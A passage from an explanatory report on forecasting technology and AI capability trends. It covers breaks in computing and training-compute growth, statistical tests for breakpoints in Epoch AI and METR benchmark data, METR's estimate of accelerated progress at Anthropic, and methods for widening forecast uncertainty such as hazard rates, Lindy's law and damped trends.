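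Lohn and Musser, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly calculated in 2022 that if the trend continued, training the largest model would cost more than annual US GDP by 2026. Patterson quotes this as a "Malthusian" prediction because it leaves out improvements in chips and methods that make training cheaper. Those improvements could have delayed the break, but not for long, because spending was growing ninefold a year.

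OpenAI's trend line also ended on an unusually large training run, that of the Go program AlphaGo Zero in 2017. GPT-3, in 2020, used only about twice as much compute. At the old trend's growth rate, it would have used several hundred times as much. Part of the apparent break therefore comes from the 2018 chart ending on such a large run.

Growth since then has been closer to Epoch AI's rate. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 1,600 times as much compute as training GPT-3, so compute grew a little over fourfold a year.

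Another slowdown looks likely. If the computing power used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year and the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of new chips doubles each year. Starting from 1%, that share would reach 100% in less than seven years. Developers could delay this by training for longer or using less precise arithmetic, but eventually one of the two growth rates has to change.

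### Does a new technology keep the trend going?

In "The Law of Accelerating Returns" (2001), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil argued that each technology improves slowly, then quickly, and then reaches its limits. By then people depend on cheaper computing, so they invest in an alternative, which takes over. Electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, then vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. On this view, the cost of computation could keep falling even if Moore's law ended.

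The period from 1945 to 2006 is good evidence for this. Computing got cheaper quickly in every decade as vacuum tubes gave way to transistors and then to microprocessors. The decline in cost began twenty years before Moore's forecast. Microprocessors have a similar history. Hennessy (2019), in *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing*, describes a roughly million-fold improvement over 40 years, or 1.4-fold a year. Handling more digits at once contributed a factor of 4, running several instructions at once a factor of 10 to 20, using many cores a factor of about 32, and faster switching a factor of more than 1,000.

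The argument does much worse before 1945. Electromechanical calculators replaced mechanical ones, but the cost of computation barely fell. Kurzweil expected progress to speed up over time, so slow early growth doesn't refute his view, but it shows that a new technology need not bring fast progress. Even after 1945, yearly growth ranged from 1.24-fold to 2.10-fold. A forecaster may know that a successor will arrive without knowing how fast it will improve, which makes an enormous difference over twenty years.

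*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) finds that the cost of computation, including on new kinds of chips and in the cloud, kept falling at its old pace until the mid-2010s and then fell more slowly. GPUs and cloud computing thus seem to have made up for the end of Dennard scaling for about ten years, but not completely since then.

The new chips did not help everyone, since they are specialised. Patterson describes them as doing a few things very well and everything else poorly. A company training neural networks could move its work to GPUs and match or beat the old trend, but a company whose program has to run one step at a time got only the 1.09-fold growth of ordinary processors. Kurzweil's argument works only for tasks that can move to the new technology, so a forecaster has to check whether the task in question can.

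### Changing the metric after a break

A trend can also seem to continue because people have changed what they measure. Strohmaier and colleagues show that the speed of each core in TOP500 supercomputers stopped improving in the late 2000s. The speed of each chip kept rising at the same rate because manufacturers put more cores on it, so the trend looks unbroken when speed is measured per chip.

The textbook's processor series has a milder form of the same problem. Since 2007 the fastest results have come from software that automatically spreads a program over several cores, so some of the growth in the 1.23-fold period and later is not growth in single-core speed. The true break in 2003 was probably larger than it appears in the series.

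Less precise arithmetic can also hide a break. The TOP500 ranking requires calculations with 64-bit numbers, but many tasks, including AI training, can use shorter ones. The American supercomputer El Capitan is 9.6 times as fast on a companion test that allows shorter numbers as it is on the main test. At the recent growth rate of 1.4-fold a year, switching tests would look like nearly seven years of progress. It would also change the ranking, because LineShine comes first on the main test and fourth on the companion test.

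Changing the metric is reasonable when the new one is closer to what people need. An AI developer, for example, has good reason to count lower-precision calculations. But the old forecast should still be judged by the old metric, and the new metric needs its own history, starting before the break. Otherwise the forecaster mixes a one-time gain, such as the move to lower-precision numbers, into the growth rate and extends that rate for twenty years.

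### How often the slope changed

The table gives the breaks in each series as yearly multiples. The break date for transistors is the least certain, because estimates of when Moore's law began to fail range from about 2000 to the mid-2010s.

| Series | Date of break | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | About 1944 | 1.006 | 1.57 |
| Computing per dollar | About 1985 | 1.24 | 2.10 |
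| Transistors per chip | About 2010 | 1.41 | 1.25 |
| Processor speed | 1986 | 1.25 | 1.52 |
| Processor speed | 2003 | 1.52 | 1.23 |
| Processor speed | 2011 | 1.23 | 1.12 |
| Processor speed | 2015 | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| Slowest TOP500 machine | 2008 | 1.91 | 1.55 |
| All TOP500 machines | About 2013 | 1.82 | 1.40 |
| GPU calculations per dollar | None found, 2006–2021 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Training compute | 2012 | 1.41 | 11.6 |
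| Training compute | About 2018 | 11.6 | 5 |

Together, the seven series have 11 changes of slope in about 390 years of records, or roughly 0.3 per decade for each series. If the chance were constant, a computing trend would have about a 3% chance of changing slope in the next year and a 43% chance of doing so at least once in the next twenty years. The yearly figure is almost thirty times AI Impacts' rate for large, robust jumps.

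The estimated rate of trend changes depends heavily on the choice of series. Processor speed alone had 0.9 changes per decade, which would mean a 9% chance of a change next year and an 84% chance over twenty years. GPU price-performance had none, but its record covers only 15 years. Counting only the years since 1980 raises the overall rate to about 0.4 per decade, because it leaves out a long period of slow and poorly measured progress.

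The breaks are not independent either. Limits on power help explain the processor break of 2003 and probably the TOP500 break of 2013. The small drop from 1.12 to 1.09 in 2015 also counts as much as the change of 1944, when computing per dollar went from almost no growth to doubling every 18 months. Leaving out the 2015 drop would reduce the rate for processor speed to 0.7 per decade.

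## Breaks in AI benchmark trends and how they are detected

Breaks in computing trends are easy to see because the records cover decades. The main measures of AI capability cover only about two to seven years, and a single strong model can change the slope of the trend line. Analysts therefore use statistical tests to decide whether a trend has broken.

### Testing for a break with two lines

The usual test is piecewise regression. The analyst first fits one straight line by minimizing the residual sum of squares (RSS), the total of the squared distances between the points and the line. The analyst then fits two lines that meet at a breakpoint. A computer tries thousands of breakpoint dates, finds the best pair of lines for each, and keeps the date with the smallest RSS.

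Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so a smaller RSS does not prove that there was a break. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) therefore adds a penalty for complexity:

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

Here n is the number of data points and k is the number of values the analyst has to estimate. The analyst prefers the model with the lower score. A single line requires two values, while two joined lines require four, because they add a second slope and the date of the break. With 20 points, the two extra values add 2 ln 20, or about 6, to the score, so the joined lines score lower only if they reduce the RSS by at least 26%. The required reduction is 37% with 10 points and 9% with 100.

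This penalty is somewhat too lenient, because trying thousands of dates makes it more likely that one will fit well by chance. For example, if the newest model scores unusually high, a breakpoint just before it lets the second line pass exactly through that score.

### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI applied this test to the ECI, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept the 17 that had set a new record and searched for breakpoints only between the 10th and 90th percentiles of their release dates. Limiting the search this way reduces the risk of mistaking a lucky score by the last model for a break, but it also prevents the test from finding a very recent break.

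The best breakpoint was 8 April 2024. The ECI rose by 8.3 points a year before it and by 15.5 afterwards, 1.85 times as fast. The BIC was 50.4 for one line and 47.0 for two, which implies that the second line cut the residual sum of squares by about 42%. With 17 data points, a cut of 28% would have been enough for the BIC to favour two lines. The single line still accounted for about 94% of the variation in scores, so a close fit to a straight line is poor evidence that a trend hasn't broken.

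According to Epoch AI, the BIC scores imply a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favour of a break. The ECI record alone doesn't settle whether a break occurred, because the probability also depends on how likely a break seemed beforehand. Someone who thought a break was as likely as not would now put the probability at 85%. The computing trends in the previous section changed slope about 0.3 times per decade, which gives an 11% chance of a change in four years. Someone who started from that figure would now be at about 41%.

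Epoch AI also resampled its data 2,000 times, and a fit with two lines had a better BIC than a fit with one in about 80% of those samples. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two slopes ran from 1.3 to 3.1, so even if there was an acceleration, its size is quite uncertain.

How soon the test could detect a new acceleration depends on how closely models' scores follow the trend. Suppose a new leading model appears every two months, scores have risen along a line of 14 points a year for the past two years, and the pace then doubles. If scores typically miss the line by one point, a rough calculation suggests that the test would select the two-line fit after about four months. If they miss it by two points, a clear result would take closer to six months. Only two or three new models would have appeared by then, too few to tell a faster slope from a one-time jump.

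### Why the date is hard to pin down

The breakpoint's date is less certain than its existence. One analyst refitted METR's time horizons a few thousand times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the record-setting models. Two lines clearly fitted the data better than one. In the middle half of the runs, the breakpoint fell between late February and early May 2024, but in the earliest 5% it fell no later than the start of 2023. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of March 2023 to August 2024 for the ECI breakpoint, and estimated a breakpoint of October 2024 when it fitted METR's data.

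The date of the break is uncertain because two lines that meet at a shallow angle stay close together near the meeting point. Moving the ECI breakpoint by three months, with both slopes unchanged, shifts the later line by only 1.8 points, and a small change in the slopes can offset much of that shift. The error in a single model's score is larger. The 90% interval for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, runs from 118 to 131.

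The method can also place the breakpoint too early when scores jump, because its two lines have to meet. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. In a later edition of the ECI, Epoch AI scored o1-mini about 4 points above that month's best non-reasoning model and found that the frontier has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. If scores jumped by 4 points in September and the slope rose by 8 points a year, the new line extended backwards would cross the old one six months earlier, in March. A breakpoint in April is therefore roughly what the method would produce if the real change came in September.

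Something other than reasoning models must also have contributed to the acceleration, because the best score among non-reasoning models rose only 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024, then 11 points in the following year. One candidate is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, often at tasks that a program can check.

### A change of slope or the end of a plateau?

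The ECI scores can also be read as two fast periods separated by a plateau of about a year. From Google's GLaM in December 2021 to GPT-4 in March 2023, the record rose by about 13 points a year. No model then beat GPT-4 until Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, which did so by less than a point. From there to November 2025, the record rose by 16 points a year. On this reading, the slope before April 2024 is an average of the first fast period and the plateau.

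The early scores are too uncertain to establish this. For example, GLaM's 90% interval runs from 89 to 116. Epoch AI says its conclusions barely change when it excludes models from before 2023, but the plateau then makes up most of the earlier period.

METR's longer record has a similar but milder pattern. In the figures Epoch AI used, the longest time horizon doubled roughly every six months between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4, grew by 60% in the next year, and then doubled about every four months until November 2025. Growth still accelerated, but by less than it would seem from a comparison with 2023 alone.

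The two descriptions lead to different forecasts. A forecaster who sees a lasting change of slope would extend the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) at about 15 points a year, while one who expects more plateaus might use the average since 2021, about 11 points a year. After five years, the forecasts would differ by about 20 points, as much as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

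The two-line test can only compare a straight line with a sudden bend. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves on four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

| Curve | Formula for the metric y at time t | What it implies |
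|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | A constant rate |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump and a change of slope |
| Piecewise linear | One line or two, chosen by the BIC | At most one change of slope |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | A slope that rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | A slope that keeps rising |
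| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | A slope that rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite value at date t₀ |

Epoch AI compared the curves using expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured the error of its predictions for later models, added the next model to the data, and repeated the process. This method needs no separate penalty for complexity like the one in the BIC, because a curve that is too flexible tends to fit noise in the early data and then predict later scores badly. Before running the test, Epoch AI chose the average error over the six months after the fitted data as its main measure.

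More frequent releases can make progress look faster, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. One version used only record-setting models, another used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two converted the records into daily values. Epoch AI also checked whether leaving out one model, or a tenth of a daily series, would change which curve ranked first. The broad conclusions were the same in all four versions.

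Three metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models showed a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML V2, a single line predicted best. Its early record may be too short to reveal a break, or recent training may have concentrated on other kinds of task, in which case the acceleration is real but narrower than the three metrics suggest.

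The winning curve would not have helped a forecaster in early 2024, because there were no reasoning models yet to fit a line to. The piecewise fit can represent a slowdown, but none of the eight curves levels off towards a ceiling, and Epoch AI constrained several of them so that they could only accelerate. The study is therefore a much better test of whether progress sped up than of whether it was about to slow down.

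### Curves that agree about the past

Several accelerating curves did nearly as well as the reasoning split on each metric, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not pin down a growth rate. Six-month predictions can't separate these curves. Suppose the time horizon is now doubling three times a year. A straight line on the logarithmic scale implies 1.5 doublings in the next six months, while a hyperbola on the same scale that has the same slope today and becomes infinite in four years implies 1.7. The predicted time horizons differ by only 16%, whereas the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under 2 hours to over 20 hours in the data Epoch AI used.

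After three years, the line gives a horizon 512 times today's and the hyperbola gives one about 70 billion times today's. A forecaster has to choose between them on other grounds, such as the cause of the acceleration and whether it can continue.

The essay *METR Time Horizons* puts growth in the time horizon at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, but forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. That share can grow quickly only while it is small, so the boost from raising it, like the early surge in training compute, could not last. By November 2026, METR's data showed little sign of that slowdown. Newsroom America reported a doubling time of four months, which is eightfold growth a year.

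### METR's estimate for Anthropic

In November 2026, METR estimated that, after a more recent break, Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers uncertainty within METR's main analysis but not the choice of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1, which would be hardly any break, to 2.9.

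METR's overall judgment is that Anthropic is probably improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 on well-specified tasks. It added that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The newsletter thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, labels this range a confidence interval, but METR's wording, which the newsletter quotes, describes a judgment and not a calculated interval. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

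According to Bot Mutiny, the estimate fell from 1.9 for Anthropic alone to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The acceleration may also have been stronger at Anthropic. Someone forecasting the whole field should give more weight to the lower number, since it covers all developers.

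The baseline is another source of doubt. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. The possible plateau after GPT-4 makes this a serious concern. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025, a period that begins partway through the possible plateau.

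METR also tried to identify what caused the acceleration. It is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, and it guesses that AI's contribution to research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic's models would be improving at about 1.2 times the earlier rate without that contribution. METR calls the 80% figure very uncertain and thinks other causes probably contributed substantially in late 2025.

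Some of the evidence for AI's role is weak. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's latest model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR gave these estimates very little weight because employees put little effort into them and because faster individual work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. Its staff worked there for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews, saw internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use, and wrote a report of roughly 100 pages. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

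Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a commercial reason to welcome a report of rapid progress. But METR found that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in its August public risk report, which counts against the idea that the company was exaggerating.

### Public and unreleased models

Outsiders can roughly check the estimate because Epoch AI scores Anthropic's public models on the Epoch index. Between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's scores rose by about 13 points a year. From then to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, they rose by about 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast. The ratio falls to 1.4 if the second period ends instead with Claude Opus 5, which came out six weeks later and scored slightly lower.

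The growth rate of the record across all developers depends just as much on the end date. The record rose by about 13 points a year from September 2024 to October 2025, and by 18 points a year from then to June 2026. No public model had beaten the June record by early August, and extending the later period to August lowers its rate to 15 points a year. This helps explain how Epoch AI could describe the public frontier as a straight line since September 2024 while METR found an acceleration at Anthropic.

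METR also had scores for models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express lists three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4 and whose training ended between July and October 2026. Anthropic's document for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times the earlier rate, and adding newer unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9. thezvi thinks the unreleased models rule out a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and an unchanged slope, which someone looking only at public models could still argue for.

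An analysis that includes unreleased models has to date all models the same way. Suppose companies release models three months after training ends. If an analyst dated public models by release and the newest internal models by the end of training, an internal model dated one year after a public one would reflect 15 months of progress. The trend would seem to have sped up by 25% even if the rate of progress had not changed.

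The trend in publicly released models also depends on the delay between training and release. A growing delay would make public progress look slower than progress inside the company, and a shrinking delay would make it look faster. Testing models before release can reveal a break earlier, but only the developer and its invited evaluators can do this.

### Whether the scale creates the break

A change in the slope of ECI scores reliably indicates a change in the pace of progress only if equal gains in score represent equal improvements. Multiplying every score by ten would not change the ratio of two slopes, but stretching only part of the scale would. Suppose the best models score 100, 110, 120 and 130 in four successive years. If the step from 120 to 130 represented twice as much real improvement as each of the earlier steps, progress would have accelerated even though the scores lie on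 a straight line. Epoch AI derives its scale from an assumed relation between a model's capability and its expected score on a benchmark, and that relation does not show whether a one-point gain near the top of the scale represents as much improvement as one near the bottom.

METR's scale has a natural unit, human working time, but it has a similar problem. Fithian found that task difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so steady improvement looks like an acceleration in that range. The best models' time horizon rose from about 5 minutes in March 2023 to 30 minutes in October 2024, the period in which most analyses place the break, so this problem could have affected the estimated date. It doesn't explain why the horizon kept doubling about every four months over the following year, when it had already passed 30 minutes.

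Ceilings can distort an index in the opposite direction, making models appear to have stopped improving when their scores just can't rise much further. On a typical benchmark, a gain in capability that raises a score from 50% to 73% would raise a score of 95% to only 98%. Some benchmarks also contain faulty questions, which can keep even a perfect model below 100%. For WeirdML V2, Epoch AI corrected for scores that a model could get by guessing and for questions on which no model could get full marks.

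The agreement between metrics is also weaker evidence than it looks. The ECI, the mathematics index and METR's time horizon cover many of the same models, and all three would accelerate if companies trained heavily on programming and mathematics, so they are not independent findings. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may have sped up much less.

Past scores can also change, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when it adds benchmarks and models. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 154.0 to 153.1 between two editions, equivalent to about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. A difference of that size matters little over several years, but it can matter when the evidence for a break is two or three new models.

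### How many breaks in how many years

Treating METR's estimate for Anthropic as a break gives this count:

| Metric | Approximate years of data | Breaks found |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | 4 | 1 |
| METR's time horizon | 6.5 | 1 |
| Mathematics index | 3.5 | 1 |
| WeirdML V2 index | 2.5 | 0 |
| Anthropic's version of the ECI | 2.5 | 1 |

That is four breaks in 19 years of records, or about two per decade for each series, compared with 0.3 per decade in computing. Part of the difference may arise because analysts test AI trends every few months and publish when they notice a bend, and because many of the records begin shortly before the acceleration of 2024.

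The five series also overlap. The first three breaks in the table are almost certainly the same event, so AI progress has accelerated perhaps twice in the seven years since GPT-2, and the second acceleration is well documented at only one company. If breaks occur at a constant rate, two in seven years implies a 25% chance of another in the next year. But two events are compatible with any rate from about one break every 20 years to nearly one a year, so the chance could be as low as 5% or as high as 59%. Even the lowest of these rates gives a 64% chance of at least one break over twenty years.

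## How uncertainty grows as a trend is extended

A trend line gives one value for each future date, but a forecaster also needs to know how far the actual value is likely to be from it. This likely error grows with the length of the forecast, even if the trend never breaks. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how fast it grows by making thousands of forecasts from old data on technology costs and comparing them with the costs that followed.

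### A random walk with drift

The simplest version of their model works with y, the natural logarithm of a technology's cost. Each year y changes by a fixed amount, the drift μ, plus a random shock n, whose typical size is s:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. The drift is negative for a falling cost and positive for a rising metric. A drift of 0.7 a year means the metric doubles every year, because e^0.7 is about 2.

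The more familiar approach is to fit a straight line and treat each departure from it as temporary. If the latest value is 20% above the line, the forecaster expects the next value to be closer to it. In a random walk, shocks are permanent, so the forecast starts from the latest value, and one unusually good year raises the forecast for every later year. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short horizons.

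Such a forecast can go wrong in two ways. First, new shocks accumulate. They partly cancel each other out, so after t years their sum has a variance of s²t. Second, the forecaster has only estimated the drift. With m past yearly changes to average, the estimate has a variance of s²/m, and a forecast t years ahead repeats the same mistake t times, which contributes s²t²/m. Adding the two gives

forecast variance ≈ s²(t + t²/m)

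and the typical error is the square root of that. The two contributions are equal when t = m. A forecaster who looks less far ahead than the record goes back should worry mostly about future shocks. Beyond that distance, the uncertain slope matters more.

Suppose s is 0.3 and m is 6, so the record is about as long as METR's. The typical error is then 0.32 log units (a factor of 1.4) after one year, 1.55 (a factor of 4.7) after ten years, and 2.8 (a factor of 16) after twenty years.

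These errors are less serious for dates than for levels. With a drift of 0.7 log units a year, 1.55 log units is about 2.2 years of progress. A forecast that could be wrong by a factor of almost five about the metric's level in ten years could therefore be off by only about two years about when the metric will reach that level.

### What happened in 6,391 forecasts

Farmer and Lafond collected cost or price records for 66 technologies, including chemicals, electronics, energy sources, household goods and food. They kept the 53 that had clearly improved. Costs fell by about 1% a year for gas cookers and 57% a year for DNA sequencing.

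They tested the model by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date using only the data available then. From each date, they used the previous five yearly changes to forecast every later year in the record, up to twenty years ahead. They divided each error by the technology's recent noise so that they could plot errors for gas cookers and DNA sequencing on the same graph.

The errors grew with distance roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The best-fitting explanation was that shocks are correlated over time, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. A model with correlated shocks matched the errors well at nearly every distance. However, Farmer and Lafond chose the strength of the correlation to get this match, and averaging the estimates for individual technologies gave a much weaker correlation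 (0.25 instead of 0.63).

A short record also gives a poor estimate of the noise, and this multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), or 5/3 when m is 6. With both corrections, the ten-year error in the example rises from 1.55 to roughly 2.6 log units, or 3.7 years of progress.

Forecast errors fell as Farmer and Lafond increased the number of past changes they used from 4 to 16, by about as much as one would expect if each technology had a stable rate of progress. If rates had changed often, the older data would have been misleading, and forecasts from shorter records would have been more accurate.

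The cost records contain several clear breaks, which Farmer and Lafond did not try to model. The forecast periods included these breaks, so the measured errors already reflect their effects. Breaks in ordinary technologies were evidently not frequent or large enough to make twenty-year forecasts useless.

However, the test somewhat overstates how accurate the forecasts would have been. Farmer and Lafond dropped the 13 other technologies after looking at their full records, which nobody had at the time of the forecast. A technology that improved for ten years and then got more expensive would probably have been dropped, even though extrapolating its trend would have produced a large error. Even among the 53 technologies they kept, progress more than eleven years ahead tended to be slower than forecast, although few records were long enough to check this.

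The model also gives very different margins of error for different technologies. Fast-improving technologies are usually noisier, but the error in a forecast date depends on noise relative to drift. Yearly drift was 0.50 and noise 0.24 for transistors, compared with 0.10 and 0.15 for solar modules. Under the full model, the error in a ten-year forecast is about 2.3 years of progress for transistors and more than 7 for solar modules. Farmer and Lafond expected solar modules to keep getting about 10% cheaper each year, a more than fivefold fall in price between 2013 and 2030, but gave a 5% chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

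Much of the noise in AI measures is measurement error, which is probably a smaller problem in a list of prices. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A random walk treats an overestimate in the latest value as a permanent gain. The error also raises the drift, which depends only on the first and last values in the record. If the last value in a six-year record is 0.5 log units too high, the drift is too high by 0.08 a year and the ten-year forecast by 1.3, nearly two years of progress at the rate above. Averaging the values for the last few models before forecasting would reduce this error.

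### Adding breaks to the forecast

Someone who thinks AI trends break more often than the trend in polystyrene's cost has to add the extra breaks explicitly. This is usually done with a hazard rate, h, the chance per unit of time that a trend breaks, given that it hasn't broken yet. If h is constant, the chance of no break in T years is exp(−hT). With h at 0.2 a year, there is an 18% chance of a break within one year and an 86% chance within ten. That rate is between the two found earlier, about 0.03 a year for computing trends and 0.3 for AI.

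Even when a break is likely, it could go in either direction, so the forecaster has to say what kinds of break could happen and how probable each one is, then combine them with the unbroken trend. In practice, the forecaster runs a simulation that draws a date and a kind of break, follows the metric along the new path, adds the ordinary noise, and repeats this thousands of times.

In an example simple enough to calculate directly, the trend rises by 0.7 a year, h is 0.2, and the noise and record length are the same as before. Each break is equally likely to be one of four kinds: a jump equal to one year of progress, a 50% increase in slope, a 50% decrease in slope, or a permanent plateau.

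| | One year ahead | Ten years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the trend has broken | 18% | 86% |
| Average progress without breaks, in log units | 0.70 | 7.0 |
| Average progress with breaks | 0.72 | 6.2 |
| Typical error without breaks | 0.32 | 1.55 |
| Typical error with breaks | 0.37 | 3.1 |

Trend breaks add little error to a forecast for next year. A break probably won't happen in that time, and if one does, the new slope will have had only about six months, on average, to affect the result. Over ten years, breaks double the typical error, to about 4.5 years of progress, because the error from an early break accumulates for most of the decade.

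Allowing for a trend break changes the central forecast much less than it changes the width of the range. A faster slope and a slower slope cancel in the average, but both widen the range. Average progress falls here only because the plateau reduces it by more than the jump raises it. A forecaster who expects a break but has no idea of its direction should therefore keep the central forecast about the same and make the range much wider.

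The example allows only one break, but a hazard rate of 0.2 per year implies two per decade on average, and the second might undo the first. Real plateaus also end, after an average of 21 years in AI Impacts' series. If the record used to estimate s contained a jump, s already includes some of its effect, so adding breaks separately could count that effect twice.

### Lindy's law

All of this requires a hazard rate for trend breaks, and for AI the evidence is consistent with anything from about one break every twenty years to nearly one a year. Lindy's law is a rule for when the rate is completely unknown. Scott Alexander applied it to AI in May 2026 in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten), while arguing against people who expect progress to level off soon merely because every exponential eventually must.

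Suppose a trend has lasted T years and will last L years in total. If we happen to be looking at a random moment in its life, the fraction already behind us, T/L, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend will break within the next t years if L is less than T + t, which is the same as T/L being greater than T/(T + t). So

chance of a break within t years = t/(T + t)

Alexander dated the current era of AI to 2019, which made T seven years. The chance of a break within two more years is then 2/9, or 22%.

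The same formula follows from hazard rates. If a trend's hazard rate h is constant but unknown, and its possible values have an exponential distribution with mean 1/T, then averaging exp(−ht) over those values gives T/(T + t), the chance of no break according to Lindy's law. Not knowing the rate makes long survival more likely, because some of the possible rates are very low. When T is 7 years, Lindy's law gives a trend a 74% chance of breaking within twenty years, compared with 94% if the hazard rate were known to be 1/7.

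| Method | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate of 0.03 | 3% | 6% | 26% | 45% |
| Hazard rate of 0.2 | 18% | 33% | 86% | 98% |
| Lindy's law, counting from 2019 | 13% | 22% | 59% | 74% |
| Lindy's law, counting from April 2024 | 32% | 49% | 83% | 91% |

The last row shows how much the estimate depends on the starting date. Astral Codex Ten tells readers to count from the last time the trend changed. Epoch AI estimates that the ECI trend last changed in April 2024, about two years and a month before Alexander wrote. Starting from that date puts the chance of a break within two years at about 49%, more than double the published figure. Epoch AI's interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, which gives a chance between 39% and 53%.

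Alexander was asking whether AI progress would flatten out, and his choice is defensible for that question. An acceleration in 2024 is no sign of flattening, so the growth had arguably gone on for seven years. But 22% is too low for the chance of any change in slope. If METR's later finding of faster progress at Anthropic since October 2025 holds, one trend had already broken seven months before he wrote.

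Setting t equal to T in the formula gives exactly 50%, so the median remaining life of a trend equals its age so far. Alexander writes that a process will go on, "on average", for about as long as it already has, but the mean is infinite because very long survivals are too common. A trend that has lasted seven years has an even chance of ending within the next seven, a 10% chance of lasting another 63 years and a 1% chance of lasting almost another 700.

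The rule's weakness is its assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment. People made graphs of AI progress because it had become impressive, and they pay most attention after a fast stretch, which could come near the start of the trend or near its end. The rule also ignores the rates at which other technologies' trends have broken, which are the best evidence for a trend with such a short history. Alexander recommends the rule only to someone who treats AI as a black box, and thinks a forecaster who understands the process should use that knowledge instead.

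### Damped trends

Another way to allow for breaks is to bend the forecast. In a damped trend, which Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie introduced in 1985, each year's predicted growth is a fixed fraction φ of the year before. The total growth over t years is

μ(φ + φ² + … + φ^t)

which approaches μφ/(1 − φ) and goes no further. If μ is 0.7 and φ is 0.9, the forecast rises by 0.63 in the first year and 4.1 over ten years, compared with 7.0 for the straight line. It never rises by more than 6.3, or nine years of progress at the original rate.

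A damped trend can describe sudden stops as well as a smooth slowdown. Suppose a metric has a chance of 1 − φ each year of reaching a permanent plateau and otherwise grows at the full rate. The chance that it is still growing after k years is φ^k, so its average path is exactly the damped trend. AI Impacts' series stalled at a rate of about 4% per year, which corresponds to a φ of 0.96. The average forecast is then 8 years' worth of full-rate progress in the next ten years and 13.4 in the next twenty. The twenty-year average combines a 44% chance that the metric grows at the full rate throughout with a 56% chance that it stops somewhere along the way.

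Damped trends have a good record in the M competitions, which test forecasting methods on large collections of real data. In both M3, with 3,003 series, and M4, with 100,000, damping the trend gave smaller average errors than extending the same kind of trend undamped. The usual explanation is that a recent burst of growth is partly luck, so a forecast that follows it too far overshoots.

It is doubtful how much of this applies to technology, because those series were mostly business, economic and population data, and the longest forecasts reached six years. A small error in φ has little effect over six years but a large one over twenty. In the example, the twenty-year forecast is 11.4 log units with a φ of 0.98 and 5.5 with a φ of 0.9, a difference of about 350-fold in the metric. The slow progress that Farmer and Lafond found beyond eleven years mildly supports some damping. The main AI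 measures are evidence against it, since they have sped up, and a damped forecast made in early 2024 would have been further below the actual values than a straight line.

### Physical and supply limits

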